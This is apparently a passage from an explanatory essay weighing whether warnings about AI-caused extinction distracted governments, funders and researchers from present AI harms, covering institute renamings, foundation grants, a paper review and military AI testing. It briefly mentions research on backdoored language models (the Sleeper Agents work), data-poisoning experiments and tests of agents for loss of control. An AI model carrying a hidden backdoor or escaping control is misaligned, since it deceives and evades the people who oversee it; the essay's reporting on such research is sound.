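The record from 2023 shows little sign that extinction warnings distracted policymakers from present risks. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and elections. Britain's AI Safety Summit the following month fits the claim better, because three of its four sessions on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction. Its organisers replied that an international meeting should concentrate on global dangers and leave the rest to existing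 bodies. A House of Lords committee sided with the critics. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports the committee's view that apocalyptic fears are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer threats, starting with cyberattacks.

Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes around the time of the summit and renamed them in 2025. In February the British institute became the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and help with making weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new duties included checking foreign AI systems for backdoors.

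The institutes moved towards security. If fear of extinction had been driving these governments' decisions, the institutes should have moved away from security and further towards extinction risk. For tampering, the change is close to the opposite of what the distraction claim predicts.

The critics of 2023, who cared more about bias, lost ground in Britain, but ministers didn't drop bias in order to work on extinction. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) suggests another cause. The American institute's remit then ran from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills, and one person who attended a government advisory meeting worried that conservatives would come to hear "AI safety" as "woke AI". The LessWrong post reverses the distraction claim, arguing that ethics campaigns damaged work on extinction by making the word "safety" so unpopular in Washington.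 That causal claim also has little evidence behind it. A commenter on the post noted that Hoes and Gilardi's result doesn't show that worry about present harms leaves concern about extinction intact.

An institute's name shows what ministers want voters to notice, which may differ from what its staff do. The British institute kept studying loss of control after it was renamed, as its 2026 tests of agents show. It also helped run the 250-document poisoning experiments. Britain created the institute partly out of fear of extinction, so some of the best research on tampering may exist partly because of warnings about extinction.

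Nor did Coxon's resignation stop work on security, since British ministers tabled their amendment on AI security incidents six weeks later.

### Money and researchers

A funder can't give the same pound to two projects, so some trade-off is unavoidable. Brookings argued in 2025 that urgent harms should come first partly because researchers' resources were shrinking. The distraction claim is more specific and requires that groups working on present harms received less than they would have without the warnings.

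The analyst who studied searches in 2023 also looked at grants from two large American foundations. The table shows the Ford Foundation's 2021 and 2023 grants to two groups that work on present harms.

| Recipient and funder | Earlier grant | Grant in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League, from Ford | $570,000 over five years (2021) | $1.33 million over three years |
| Distributed AI Research Institute, from Ford | $1 million over three years (2021) | $1.1 million over two years |

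The annual value of the first grant nearly quadrupled, and that of the second rose by about two-thirds. The MacArthur Foundation also gave the first group $500,000 in 2023. It had given the second group $1 million in 2021, but the analyst listed no new grant to that group. In November 2023, ten philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Foundations take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may predate the warnings. The groups might also have received more without the warnings. The figures make a sudden collapse in funding very unlikely, but they don't rule out a slower loss.

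Neither group works mainly on tampering, and companies pay for most of the protection against it. Alarm about advanced AI seems to have increased their budgets for this, judging by IBM's May 2026 survey, though the respondents were reacting to news about cyberattacks, not predictions of extinction.

If extinction warnings drew researchers away from present risks, the change would show in what they publish or where they work. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) describes a review of 383 peer-reviewed AI safety papers she did with Balint Gyevnar. Very few dealt explicitly with extinction. The rest concerned engineering problems and cybersecurity, and about two-thirds of all the papers proposed or tested a practical remedy.

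The review ended on 1 November 2023, five months after the statement, and peer review can take longer than that. It therefore shows that concern about extinction hadn't taken over the field before the warnings became famous, but not what happened afterwards. It also left out unreviewed work, including much of what AI companies publish. Kasirzadeh herself still thinks talk of extinction sidelines engineers who repair today's systems and makes practical lawmakers wary of anything that sounds like science fiction. Her complaint is about who gets heard, which a count of papers doesn't measure.

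Research on extinction risk and research on present risks also overlap. The Sleeper Agents team studied backdoors because it was worried about misaligned models, but backdoors are also a present security problem, so it would be wrong to count the experiment as time taken away from present risks. A fairer measure would track individual security specialists and record how many left work on deployed systems and what their successors did.

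### Testing military AI

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, argue that extinction warnings lower the standards that present systems have to meet.

Engineers who build safety-critical equipment usually have to show that dangerous failures are rarer than an agreed threshold. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that no such thresholds exist for the large AI models that armed forces now want. AI companies and safety organisations have instead used their own idea of acceptable risk, based on a supposed arms race and on speculation about extinction. Khlaaf and Myers West call this "safety revisionism" because it replaces established methods and terms with vague ones. They say it leads the military to adopt AI faster and with weaker safety and security.

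Testing for catastrophic risks can displace the tests that a commander needs. Suppose an army finds that a model couldn't help someone make a nerve agent and calls the model safe, without measuring how often it mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier or checking whether an enemy poisoned its training images.

The Straits Times' *Military is the missing word in AI safety discussions* observed in 2024 that none of the new safety institutes governed military AI. Khlaaf has also argued that AI is too inaccurate for life-and-death decisions, according to The Progressive's *End the Use of AI in Warfare* (2026). In July 2026 AI Now and the monitoring group Airwars published a visual account of how errors in data and analysis can build up and lead to civilian deaths. The Nation goes further, arguing that speculation about uncontrollable AI helps people avoid thinking about AI that obeys. Its main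 example is Lavender, a program that Israel's army reportedly used to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza. The army disputes parts of that account. Nobody has suggested that anyone tampered with Lavender, so if The Nation is right, the neglected danger in this case is how an army chose to use AI.

Khlaaf and Myers West have had few direct replies, but some people think fear can be useful. Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, argue that governments tend to control a technology only once people see how extreme its dangers are. Fear of nuclear war built support for arms control, and pressure from scientists and others helped produce the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons. These examples answer only part of the argument, because the public feared weapons that already existed, while Khlaaf and Myers West object to using fear of systems that don't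 yet exist as an excuse for testing existing ones badly.

Anthropic's experience is another possible reply. Some of its staff are among the loudest voices warning of extinction, and Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, says that the US government tried to retaliate against the company for limiting how armed forces could use its models. So people who warn of extinction don't always accommodate the military. But a company can limit how a model is used without anyone having measured how often the model fails.

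The weakest part of the argument is that it blames lower standards on both fear of extinction and fear of losing an arms race, when the second can lower standards without the first. Texas Public Radio reports that Trump and his advisers overwhelmingly favour faster AI development, and that their allies in the technology industry play down safety concerns while insisting that America must beat China. Officials who dismiss the danger of extinction are unlikely to accept weaker tests because of it. Procurement records could settle the matter if they showed which fear led officials to accept a model that nobody had tested in the traditional way.
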